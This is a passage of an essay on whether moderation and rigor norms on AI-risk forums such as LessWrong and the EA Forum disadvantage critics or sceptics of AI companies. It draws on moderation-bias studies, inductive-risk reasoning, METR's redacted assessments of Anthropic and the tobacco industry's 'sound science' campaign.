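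Conservative, transgender and Black users made similar complaints about losing different kinds of posts. Conservatives described losing posts that platforms considered offensive, false or hateful, and Haimson and colleagues judged that the platforms were often following their own rules. Transgender users lost posts about being transgender or queer, and posts that moderators had classed as adult even though they complied with the guidelines. Black users often lost posts about racism. The researchers concluded that many of the posts transgender and Black users lost had broken no rule or fell into grey areas.

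That distinction relies on what users remembered and chose to describe, and on the judgement of the researchers, who say they take "a social justice perspective". A conservative reader might draw the line between justified and unjustified removals elsewhere. But the study shows that two groups can both lose many posts for quite different reasons.

Research on Reddit gives a more direct sign of biased moderation. Justin Huang, Jangwon Choi and Yuqin Wan studied over a hundred subreddits, covering more than 600 million comments according to Dataconomy (2024). Moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics. Huang told Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, that the bias occurred on both sides, but he did not quantify it. Moderators were only slightly more partisan than other users. On a scale from 0 (staunch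 Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62.

There is some evidence against the innocent explanation that people who comment among their opponents are ruder. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political argument on Reddit, cites research in which users who deliberately engaged with opposing views used less hostile language than others but received fewer upvotes from their own communities. This penalty would not show up in a count of removals, but on a forum that ranks posts by karma, it could matter more than anything the moderators do.

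Tech Policy Press' *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship* found little evidence that platforms moderate conservatives too heavily. This and the finding about subreddits can both be true, because a large platform relies heavily on automated systems and central policies, whereas a subreddit relies on members who have opinions about the subject. LessWrong and the EA Forum are more like subreddits in this respect.

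An experiment described in *Nautilus*' "The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet" suggests that people who identify strongly with a cause are the most likely to moderate with bias. Participants decided which comments to remove from a political discussion, and the researchers measured their "identity fusion", the degree to which a person's sense of self has merged with a cause. Strongly fused people removed almost 30% of the comments that conflicted with their politics and about 16% of those they found more agreeable. Weakly fused people removed about 20% of both.

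These rates do not show whether the committed participants honestly saw more incivility in their opponents or just wanted them gone. The difference affects what could be done about it, because moderators who perceive rudeness only in opponents will believe they are being fair. Either way, the result is worrying for forums about AI risk, where people often volunteer because they think everyone's survival is at stake. Strong commitment is common among people who want the AI companies stopped, and some employees may be just as committed to their company's mission. Sceptics have the most to fear from this commitment if both groups consider them wrong.

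People may also disagree about the rule itself. Appel, Pan and Roberts showed Americans false headlines that favoured either their own party or the other one. They found some evidence that Democrats preferred to leave up falsehoods that helped their party, but stronger evidence that the parties differed in principle over whether to remove misinformation at all. In a survey of 3,057 people reported in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Democrats were more likely to say they would block someone for posts that were false, racist or "mean or nasty", while Republicans were more likely to say so about "woke" posts. Similarly, two members of an AI forum may agree about what a harsh critic wrote and how rude it was, but disagree about whether the critic should stay.

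### Neutral rules with unequal effects

*Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation* uses two formal criteria that closely match the distinction between an unequal effect and biased application. In these criteria, R is whether moderators remove a comment, S is the comment's political side, and Q is whatever the rule legitimately targets, such as hate speech.

- Independence: P(R | S = left) = P(R | S = right). Moderators remove the same share of comments from each side.
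- Separation: P(R | Q, S = left) = P(R | Q, S = right). Moderators remove the same share from each side among comments that are equally hateful, or equally free of hate.

Suppose that 20% of one side's comments break a rule and 5% of the other's do, and that moderators catch 90% of the violations on each side. They will remove 18% of the first side's comments and 4.5% of the second's. This result is far from meeting independence, which requires equal removal rates for the two sides. It does meet separation, which requires equal removal rates once comments are sorted by whether they break a rule, and the moderators have not been biased. The study applied these criteria to YouTube comments. Haimson and colleagues summarise this line of research as finding that right-leaning videos had heavier comment moderation because of more misinformation, hate speech and extreme partisanship, and that political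 leaning itself made no difference.

Q is hard to measure without reintroducing the bias. If the people who decide what counts as misinformation all lean left, they may class claims as false because the claims are conservative. Separation would then appear to hold, but this finding would not show that moderation was unbiased.

Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences in platform enforcement*, describes a study he and his colleagues published in *Nature*. They randomly sampled 9,000 users from a pool of 100,000 Twitter users who had shared hashtags about the American election in October 2020. Half the sample had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half one supporting Joe Biden. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

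The researchers then looked at what the two groups had been sharing before the election. They asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites (20 mainstream, 20 hyper-partisan and 20 fake news). Because critics often accuse fact-checkers of leaning left, they also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

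A balanced panel gives each side's prejudices equal weight. If Democrats give a conservative site 2 out of 7 for trustworthiness and Republicans give it 6, a panel of Democrats would put it among the fake news sites, whereas a balanced panel would give it 4. A site gets a very low score only if people on both sides distrust it. Someone who shares many such sites is therefore sharing material that much of their own side considers unreliable, and the other side's bias can't easily explain the low scores.

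Mosleh and his colleagues found a similar pattern in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. Iyer (2024), in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, adds that political orientation was not a unique predictor of suspension. Mosleh and his colleagues conclude that a difference in suspensions is not evidence of bias when the groups also behave differently, but they do not claim to have proved that Twitter was fair. They say they would draw the same conclusion if liberals had been suspended more.

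Balanced panels cancel out opposed prejudices but not shared ones, and people on both sides may distrust a reliable site because they have never heard of it. A site's reputation is also only a rough guide to any one article, as Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) note in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*. They add that posts with links are a small fraction of what people write, so they used Community Notes instead, the system in which users of X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections to one another's posts.

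Any participating user on X can propose a Community Note on a post. X displays the note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, so the system does roughly what a balanced panel does, but for individual claims. Renault and colleagues examined 218,382 notes proposed in 2023 and the first half of 2024. About 60% were on posts by Republicans. Of the 19,569 notes that users from differing perspectives accepted, about 70% were on Republicans' posts, 2.3 times as many as on Democrats' posts. The researchers checked that Republicans were not simply writing more of the posts on X.

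Users proposed 1,011 notes on posts by Joe Biden, but only 13 won the required agreement from people with different views. A count of proposed notes would have made him look like one of the worst offenders on the platform. If partisan flagging had caused the difference between the parties, the agreement requirement should have reduced that difference, but it increased. The study could still miss misleading posts on which nobody proposed a note.

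*Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a platform whose users both write and read, and who dislike content from the other side. In the model, removing only toxic posts, regardless of ideology, can lead people to write fewer non-toxic posts, especially people in the ideological minority. This result is theoretical and may not describe any real forum. If it does, one side could gradually stop writing there even if moderators ignored ideology entirely.

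### From large platforms to small expert forums

Mosleh's method could be adapted to LessWrong or the EA Forum. A researcher would collect posts about AI companies and AI risk, hide the authors' names and the karma, and ask a panel to rate how well each post supports its claims and how it treats other people. The panel would need equal numbers of company-friendly, company-critical and sceptical members. The researcher would then compare karma, or rejections by moderators, among posts with equal ratings. If critics of the companies got less karma in this comparison, that would be good evidence that the norms are applied with bias.

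The panel would need sceptics as well as supporters and critics of the companies, because many supporters and critics assume that advanced AI could kill everyone. A panel without sceptics would look balanced but might mark down every sceptical post for ignoring what both other groups consider obvious. Hiding names is also less effective than it would be on Twitter, because regular readers recognise each other's arguments. Ordinary people can judge whether they trust a newspaper, but few could judge a long post about training methods, so the panel would have to come from the small group of people who already have a stake in the answer.

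A study would also need about 350 submissions from each side to detect reliably that moderators reject 40% of one side's posts and 30% of the other's. A forum might take years to receive that many from sceptics. The comparison also needs to include posts that moderators accepted. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) examined 263,657 items that moderators had removed from 100 subreddits, and found that for every removed item that mentioned the moderators there were 102 that did not. That ratio alone can't show whether moderators were deleting criticism of themselves. If only one in a thousand of all comments mentioned the moderators, for example, they were removing such comments at about ten times the usual rate. LessWrong's public list of rejected submissions has the same limitation unless it is compared with accepted ones.

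Biases may also matter more on a small forum. Reddit users whose comments keep getting deleted in one subreddit can usually find another on the same subject. AI risk has only three main forums, with overlapping members and few moderators, so one moderator's bias can affect much of the discussion. These forums also get fewer votes, and each downvote may be more discouraging. Oswald and colleagues found that people whose earlier comments had received upvotes were more likely to comment again the next day, though popular commenters may already have been keener to comment.

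The r/science experiment would be the easiest to repeat. A forum could show its rules to a random half of new users and track who posts, what they write and whether they return. Matias warns that other communities may get different results and encourages them to run their own tests. A forum of long essays could plausibly get a different result, because many of the comments r/science removes are jokes, and it is easier to stop joking than to learn to write a well-supported argument.

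Some people may find a forum off-putting even if it has no rules about quality. In the experiment by Oswald and colleagues, participants wrote much longer comments than they usually did on Reddit. Nobody had asked them to meet a standard of evidence, but several said they had nothing to add, and some felt "intimidated by the sophistication" of others' comments.

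## Rigor as a threshold of evidence, and who can meet it

Nearly anyone can follow a rule against jokes or insults, but a rule requiring good evidence for claims is harder to follow, because some people can get much more evidence than others. It is also harder to apply, because "rigor" covers several demands, and a claim can meet some and fail others.

### Four kinds of rigor

People who ask for more rigor may want precision, meaning a claim specific enough that it could be wrong. They may want sourcing, so that readers can see where the claim came from. They may want a formal method, such as a proof, a statistical analysis or a model with stated assumptions. Or they may want the claim to be testable, so that someone other than its author could check it.

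Suppose an employee writes anonymously that her company skipped a particular safety test before a launch on 3 May. Her claim is precise, and anyone with the company's records could test it, but readers have no source except her. A mathematical proof about how an idealised AI agent would behave meets the strictest formal standard, but it may tell us little about existing systems if nobody has shown that they satisfy its assumptions. Alfour could easily source Greenpeace's opposition to nuclear power from its own campaigns, but the word "enemy" in his claim about the organisation is so vague that a reader could accept every source and still not know whether to agree.

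A claim can also come with a source and figures and still be badly supported. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from AI that automates AI research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people inside the company used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the questions and their framing, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied substantially on evidence that was not public, so an ordinary reader could not have checked much of it.

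If a forum asks only for "rigor", each reader can pick whichever of these demands the argument fails to meet. A reader who dislikes the anonymous employee's conclusion will ask for a source, and one who dislikes the proof will ask what it predicts. Because both requests are reasonable, it is hard to see when people are making them selectively.

### Isolated demands for rigor

Scott Alexander named this kind of selectiveness in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. An isolated demand for rigor is a strict standard that someone applies to a conclusion they dislike and waives for other conclusions. Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who held that nobody can step in the same river twice, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. When a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow can't be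 the one the rancher owned. But when he deposits his takings at the bank, he expects to be treated as the same man next week.

Alexander's second example is closer to real arguments about research. A "Science Czar" reads a study finding that minimum wages help the economy. If they had no effect, a result like this would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. He asks for a threshold of 1%. The economists take five years to meet it, and he objects that their study shows only a correlation. They run a randomised trial across whole countries, and he worries that other teams ran similar trials and never published them. Each objection is sound, and Alexander strongly sympathises with the first. But when another team finds a statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction at six restaurants in Ohio, the Czar declares the matter settled.

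Nobody could have identified the Czar's bias from his objections alone, without also seeing which study he accepted. Alexander objects to uneven strictness, so he has no quarrel with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who doubts the statistics behind IQ but is just as strict about everything else. A single strict comment is therefore poor evidence of an isolated demand for rigor.

It can also be unclear whether a person has one standard or two. A commenter under Alexander's essay accused Yudkowsky of applying the scientific method to everything except his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics. Others answered that Yudkowsky applies Bayesian reasoning (updating probabilities in proportion to evidence) to everything, including quantum mechanics, and regards the scientific method as a rough approximation of it. Someone defending a double standard can usually describe it as a single rule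 in this way, though that does not make every such description false.

Alfour called his reader's request for sources about Greenpeace selective, but it does not fit Alexander's pattern very well. The reader thought Alfour was probably right, so he was not resisting a conclusion he disliked, and his rule was general. The rule does set a stricter standard for blame than for praise. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much harm mistaken blame and mistaken praise each do.

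### How much evidence is enough

Suppose someone has to decide whether to act on a claim that may be false. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which is acting on the claim when it is false, and M the cost of a miss, which is ignoring it when it is true. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and ignoring the claim has an expected cost of pM. Acting is the better choice when

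pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so the person should act on any claim that is more likely true than not. The threshold falls to 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm (F = 1, M = 9), and rises to 90% if the reverse is true.

This is one way to make precise what philosophers of science call the argument from inductive risk. Richard Rudner set it out in 1953, in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments". Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than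 that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and leave other people to weigh the consequences. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 30% must first accept that 30% is the right figure, and so must decide whether the evidence for that figure is strong enough.

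Heather Douglas extended the argument in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) to choices that scientists make well before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of liver from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and counted different numbers of tumours. Classing a borderline slide as cancerous risks a false alarm, while classing it as healthy risks missing a cancer. Anyone who reads only the final probability won't see that choice. In later work Douglas argued that values may help determine how much evidence is enough, but may not serve as evidence. On this view, the severity of a possible catastrophe is a reason to investigate a weak warning, but not a reason to believe it.

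On this account, two forum members can agree completely about the evidence for a claim and still disagree about whether it is enough. Suppose both put the probability that a company is concealing a dangerous flaw at 30%. A member who thinks missing a real flaw is nine times worse than raising a false alarm will want to act, and a member who thinks the two errors are equally bad will want more evidence. Each may then accuse the other of low or unreasonable standards, when they actually disagree about how bad each kind of error would be.

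Alfour's reader can also use the formula as a defence, because an accusation needs a higher probability if a false accusation does more harm than false praise. But Alfour can use the same formula to reply that false praise may do more harm, if people who are wrongly reassured about an AI company go to work for it and help it build something lethal. Applying different standards to blame and praise is therefore not automatically an isolated demand for rigor, although someone who defends doing so ought to be able to say which harms differ.

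### The problem of enormous stakes

The formula sets a very low threshold when the possible loss is human extinction. If a miss is a million times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is about one in a million. Almost any story about how AI might kill everyone would seem to qualify, along with stories about physics experiments, hostile aliens and divine punishment, and the rule would then no longer work as a standard of evidence.

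The usual reply is that believing, publishing and acting need different thresholds, because mistakes in each do different amounts of harm. Belief does not require a cut-off based on stakes, since a person can think something is 2% likely however bad it would be. The threshold for publishing a warning clearly labelled as a guess can be low, because a false alarm mostly wastes some of readers' time and publishing gives others a chance to check the claim. The threshold should be much higher for a post that says a named executive lied, where a false accusation harms a real person.

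How much evidence an action requires depends on how much harm it would do if the concern behind it proved false. Asking a company to answer a question would do almost none. Halting AI development worldwide could delay new medicines for years. A 5% chance that a model is dangerous could therefore easily justify testing it, and be enough to justify publishing a concern about it, without justifying an accusation that its makers are lying.

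This helps, though it does not fully answer the objection. Suppose a worldwide halt would be extremely expensive but extinction would be a thousand times worse. The threshold for a halt would be about 0.1%, and nobody can reliably distinguish 0.1% from 0.01% for an event without precedent. A halt might also raise the risk, for example if only the more careful companies obeyed it, and even a tiny probability of that would have to count too. A low threshold therefore makes the decision depend on small probabilities that no available method can supply, so it does not settle the matter in favour of the alarming claim.

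People who want AI development halted do not usually rely on tiny probabilities. The median estimate of 25% in the February survey of AI safety leaders would easily pass the 10% threshold. Sceptics mostly reject that estimate, and the size of the stakes does not help settle a disagreement about probability.

### When one side holds the documents

In arguments about AI companies, evidence usually isn't equally available to everyone, because the companies own the records. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the AI companies.

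A hypothetical forum publishes only claims supported by documents. Company insiders and outside critics each submit 100 claims, and 40 of each group's claims are true. Insiders can document 30 of their true claims, while critics can document only 10 of theirs. The moderators make no mistakes, so no false claim gets through.

| | Insiders | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Claims submitted | 100 | 100 |
| True claims | 40 | 40 |
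| Published (true and documented) | 30 | 10 |
| Stopped | 70 | 90 |
| True claims among those stopped | 10 | 30 |
| Share of stopped claims that are true | 14% | 33% |

Readers of this forum see three times as many claims from insiders as from critics, although both groups were right equally often. The rule had this unequal effect even though the moderators applied it fairly. The separation criterion compares how moderators treat equal cases from each side, so its result depends on what makes two cases equal. The moderators treated both groups alike when their claims were equally documented, but they stopped 25% of the insiders' true claims and 75% of the critics'.

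A missing document is also weaker evidence against a critic's claim than against an insider's. If an insider who could easily produce a record doesn't, that suggests there is no record, but a critic often couldn't produce one even if the claim were true. If a share t of a group's claims are true and the group can document a share d of those, then the share of its undocumented claims that are true is t(1 − d)/(1 − td). When missing a true claim is four times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold for a reader's attention is a 20% chance that the claim is true. By that threshold, the average undocumented claim from a critic deserves attention, but one from an insider does not.

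That result assumes that both groups are right equally often. If only 20 of the critics' 100 claims were true and they could still document a quarter of those, 15 of the 95 stopped claims would be true, or 16%, which is close to the insiders' share. The example will therefore not persuade someone who thinks the critics are careless, and nobody knows the real proportions.

The example also makes documents seem more reliable than they are. A company can publish only its favourable results, all true and well sourced, and leave readers with a false picture that checking individual claims would not reveal.

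Insiders do not always side with the company. An employee who thinks her company is reckless may have seen proof that a confidentiality agreement bars her from sharing. A colleague who knows that an accusation is false may be unable to show it for the same reason. Secrecy therefore also helps critics whose accusations the company's records would disprove. But the company decides what to release, and it will probably release exonerating records more readily than damaging ones.

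### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An independent organisation that sees the records and reports on them might solve this problem. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over about 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase.

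Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic removed these details because they were confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

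METR's estimate is precise and comes from a named organisation that used a formal method, but outsiders can test only part of it because some of the evidence is redacted. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so another analyst with the same data might have reached a different figure.

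In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took METR to be implying that a stronger case existed than the one it was allowed to publish. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He gives the uncertainty around METR's estimated doubling of progress as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress had jumped once, with the release of the model Mythos, and had otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz was sceptical of that view but considered it valid until METR published data on unreleased models. A critic who had claimed in the summer that progress was doubling would have been about right, by METR's estimate, but would have struggled to prove it.

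The redactions are a problem for sceptics too. METR reported that it had observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. For example, a sceptic who expects a lack of computing power to slow progress cannot check whether METR considered the point properly.

Anthropic does not appear to have used its redactions to hide an unwelcome conclusion. It broadly agreed with the doubling estimate, and METR was able to publish a disagreement with the company after seeing a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

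The stated reason for the redactions is harder to judge. If faster progress at other companies is dangerous, publishing the methods that produce it could do harm. Withholding them also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Either motive would have produced much the same redactions, so we cannot infer from them which mattered more.

The British House of Commons committee on business and trade asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. She accepted that withholding the report makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), answered the same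 day that her reasoning reinforced concerns about companies "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety", and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Fear of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that promises to keep it confidential, unless Anthropic expects a leak.

METR's independence also has limits. Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But the companies it evaluates give it access and free use of their models. METR could do this work only because Anthropic invited it to, and Anthropic's critics on the forums have no such invitation.

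Other outside evaluators have had less access. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute could not run proper tests to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. A demand for independent evidence here would have ruled out both the company's reassurance and any accusation against it. A forum that applied the demand only to the accusation would be making an isolated demand for rigor.

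### The tobacco industry's "sound science"

Critics who suspect that demands for rigor protect companies have a well-documented precedent. In *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"*, Ong and Glantz (2001) used the tobacco industry's internal documents to show how Philip Morris tried to change the standard of proof for the harm done by secondhand smoke. In the United States, it used public relations firms to help create a "sound science" coalition that looked like a grassroots group of scientists and policymakers. In Europe, it promoted a code of "good epidemiological practices". Apparently independent seminars on the code took place in Europe, the United States and China between 1994 and 2000. The documents connect Philip Morris to all of them, according to UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001).

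The important part of the code was its threshold for relative risk, which is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among everyone else. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reports that the industry wanted regulators to disregard relative risks of 2 or less, and that the figures for secondhand smoke were about 1.2 and 1.3. If 10 in every 1,000 unexposed people get a disease, a relative risk of 1.2 means that 12 in every 1,000 exposed people get it. Among 10 million exposed people, that would be 20,000 extra cases, which the proposed code would not have counted as evidence of harm.

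Scientists have reasons to distrust small relative risks, since a modest difference in diet or income between two groups can produce one. This made the proposal plausible, and researchers who didn't know of Philip Morris's involvement could have supported it honestly. According to UCSF's summary, Ong and Glantz found that the threshold was arbitrary and higher than the relative risk scientists had already found for secondhand smoke. They also noted that a full assessment of a toxin uses every kind of evidence, including some from outside epidemiology.

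Other industries have used similar methods. Michaels and Monforton (2005) call the general strategy "manufacturing uncertainty" and argue that it conflicts with the basic public health principle of acting on the best evidence available. Legg and colleagues reviewed 68 publications and found eight industries that had tried to influence science or its use in policy, including alcohol, gambling, fossil fuels and pharmaceuticals. The tactics they list include pressing regulators to adopt a high standard of proof and getting evidence requirements reduced for some decisions, so that regulators can use more of the evidence that favours industry. An industry that does both is changing the standard of evidence to suit its interests. The review looked only for publications about corporate influence, so it doesn't show how often a request for better evidence is insincere.

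The comparison with AI forums fails in several places. The case against Philip Morris rests on the company's own documents, and nobody has produced similar documents showing that an AI company designed the forums' rigor norms. LessWrong's norms are older than OpenAI or Anthropic. Tobacco companies disputed that secondhand smoke was harmful, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures can catch up. Researchers could also count people with lung cancer, but nobody can calculate a relative risk for a catastrophe that has not happened, so a person who asks for better evidence of one may be pointing to a real gap.

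An AI company could still benefit from a high standard of proof even if it did nothing to create that standard. But citing the tobacco case does not answer a request for a source, and a critic who responds to every such request by mentioning Philip Morris is excusing their own side from providing evidence.

### Climate scientists and the "side of least drama"

Research on climate change suggests that high standards can bias a field even without a campaign behind them. "Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, compared scientists' projections with what happened later. Brysse and colleagues found that climate scientists, whom sceptics had accused of alarmism, had sometimes overestimated important changes but had more often underestimated them. The researchers suggested that scientific norms were partly responsible,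 because scientists value restraint, moderation and a dispassionate manner, and a dramatic prediction seems to violate all three even when the evidence supports it.

Sea level projections show how a demand for formal method can keep a danger out of a headline figure because the danger is hard to calculate. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any rapid acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists did not understand it well enough to model. The panel stated the omission openly, but anyone who used the range without the caveat was in effect assuming zero acceleration, a value nobody had good reason to expect.

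The harm a false alarm does to the person who raises it may add to the bias. In early 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic. The stratosphere warmed, no hole appeared, and critics accused them of scaremongering. If a false alarm would harm a scientist nine times as much as a miss, she will speak only when she is at least 90% sure. If a miss would harm the public nine times as much as a false alarm, the public would want to hear from her once she is 10% sure. A scientist who is careful by the standards of her profession will therefore stay silent about risks she considers between 10% and 90% likely, even though the public would want to hear about them.

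Something similar may have happened with forecasts of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. But people noticed these two forecasts because they were too low. A sceptic could point to predictions of disaster that have not come true, and only a complete record of forecasts would show which error is more common.

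The analogy with climate science is weaker still for catastrophe itself, because Brysse and colleagues could compare projections with measurements of the sea and air, and no such record exists for the risk of extinction. Incentives may also differ on a forum. A journal article gains little from drama, while on the EA Forum, according to Cheng, drama draws the most engagement. Which view is dramatic may also depend on the audience. In a newspaper, the dramatic view would be that AI may kill everyone, but on LessWrong, where many people already believe this, a cautious member may find it more awkward to write that the danger is small.

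## How LessWrong's rules work, and why it banned a persistent critic

Moderators, software and other members' votes all affect which posts LessWrong's readers see, and readers can only judge the evidence in those posts. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the site's rules hold back each position on AI, so for now we can only infer from each rule whose arguments it is likely to stop.

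### Getting a first post accepted

LessWrong's moderators review what new users write before others can see it. In 2023, when interest in AI brought a surge of newcomers, they compared a first post to an admissions essay and asked authors to make their main point clear in about three sentences. They also held posts about AI to a higher standard, because they received so many.

In a draft explanation for people whose posts they had rejected, the moderators listed ignorance of well-known replies as a common reason. Their examples were two sceptical arguments: that a mathematical theorem makes general intelligence impossible, and that people could simply unplug a dangerous computer. They said they welcomed challenges to the site's basic assumptions from people who had read the existing answers. But someone who already shares those assumptions has fewer answers to read, so the review probably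 stops a larger share of sceptics than of people already worried about AI. The moderators also complained about naive plans for making AI safe, so worried amateurs face scrutiny too.

Newcomers face the strictest rules on AI-written text too. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from using any text from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Established members could use such text if they edited it heavily. The Continuity Project's *configuration vs cultivation*, an essay critical of the policy, puts the minimum at one minute of editing per 50 words. The LessWrong team changed the policy in March 2026, as announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Members now put AI-written passages in marked blocks, and software rejects even an established member's post if the rest looks too much like machine writing. In a comment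 on the announcement, one moderator was more worried than the others that AI text would corrode the site's culture, because anyone who posts a sentence implicitly vouches that it is worth reading.

The EA Forum has milder rules on AI-written text. It used to ask authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed needlessly while others passed off barely edited AI text as their own. Since July 2026 it has been testing software that labels such posts automatically.

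These rules apply to a post regardless of its conclusion. They are probably hardest on people who use AI to correct their English, and on outside experts who want to publish a single argument and have no reason to learn the site's customs.

A new member who read LessWrong's public log of rejections to learn the rules expressed surprise in *a letter to the editor* at how many posts the site had rejected as suspected AI text. By another member's count, software had made the vast majority of these rejections, and moderators had cited the policy on AI text by hand only about 12 times in six months.

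The review can also deter people from submitting anything. In *What's Wrong With LessWrong?*, Hashem (2026) called the site a "walled garden" and preferred another forum that would not hide a post for looking unimpressive. LessWrong approved the post, and Hashem admitted that this undermined the argument.

### Votes, rate limits and the front page

Members vote on published posts, and those with more karma cast heavier votes, so the opinions of long-standing users count for more. If most of these users are worried about AI, as seems likely, this hurts sceptics. The effect on arguments about AI companies is harder to guess, because long-standing users include both fierce critics of the companies and people who work for them.

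Votes are also anonymous. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone and LessWrong's moderation team, says in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025) that even administrators look at them only when they suspect abuse, such as mass downvoting. Anonymity protects voters from retaliation, but it also means nobody routinely checks whether the same people always vote down the same conclusion.

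LessWrong's software limits how often heavily downvoted members can write, according to *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*. The limits depend on a member's total karma, the karma of their last 20 posts or comments, and the karma they earned in the past month. When the system was new, the strictest automatic limit was one comment every three days.

Suppose that 18 of a member's last 20 comments earned 2 points each, while the other two took the unpopular side of a heated argument and fell to −19 each. The total would be −2, even though readers liked most of the comments. On LessWrong this seems most likely to happen to a sceptic or a defender of an AI company. A member under a strict limit could not answer most of the people replying, and might appear to have lost the argument.

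Habryka says he needs a stronger reason to restrict people who disagree with him than people who agree. But he is comfortable judging how people argue, and he thinks LessWrong is probably the wrong place for anyone who argues from authority or dislikes speaking in probabilities. This rigor norm could exclude a lawyer or campaigner who is used to arguing differently at work, whatever they think of AI.

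Moderators also choose which posts go on the front page and leave the rest on their authors' personal blogs, where fewer people see them. Under the site's guidelines, members should explain rather than persuade. A post showing that Anthropic's safety commitments are vague could meet that standard more easily than one urging Anthropic's staff to resign. The standard probably disadvantages critics of AI companies more than defenders, because people who are content with what the companies are doing have less need to call for action. But an appeal to repeal an AI law would also have difficulty meeting it.

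The AI Alignment Forum is harder to join than LessWrong. Only researchers its organisers accept can post there directly, which probably works against sceptics and people outside the field, including those who study present harms.

### Authors who ban their critics

LessWrong also lets authors moderate the comments on their own posts. They can delete a comment or ban its writer from one or all of their posts, but they must first choose a moderation style, the strictest of which is called "Reign of Terror". When moderators announced author moderation in *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018), an author needed 100 karma to moderate on a personal blog and 2,000 on the front page. The thresholds are now 50 and 2,000, according to Zack M. Davis (2026), in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*.

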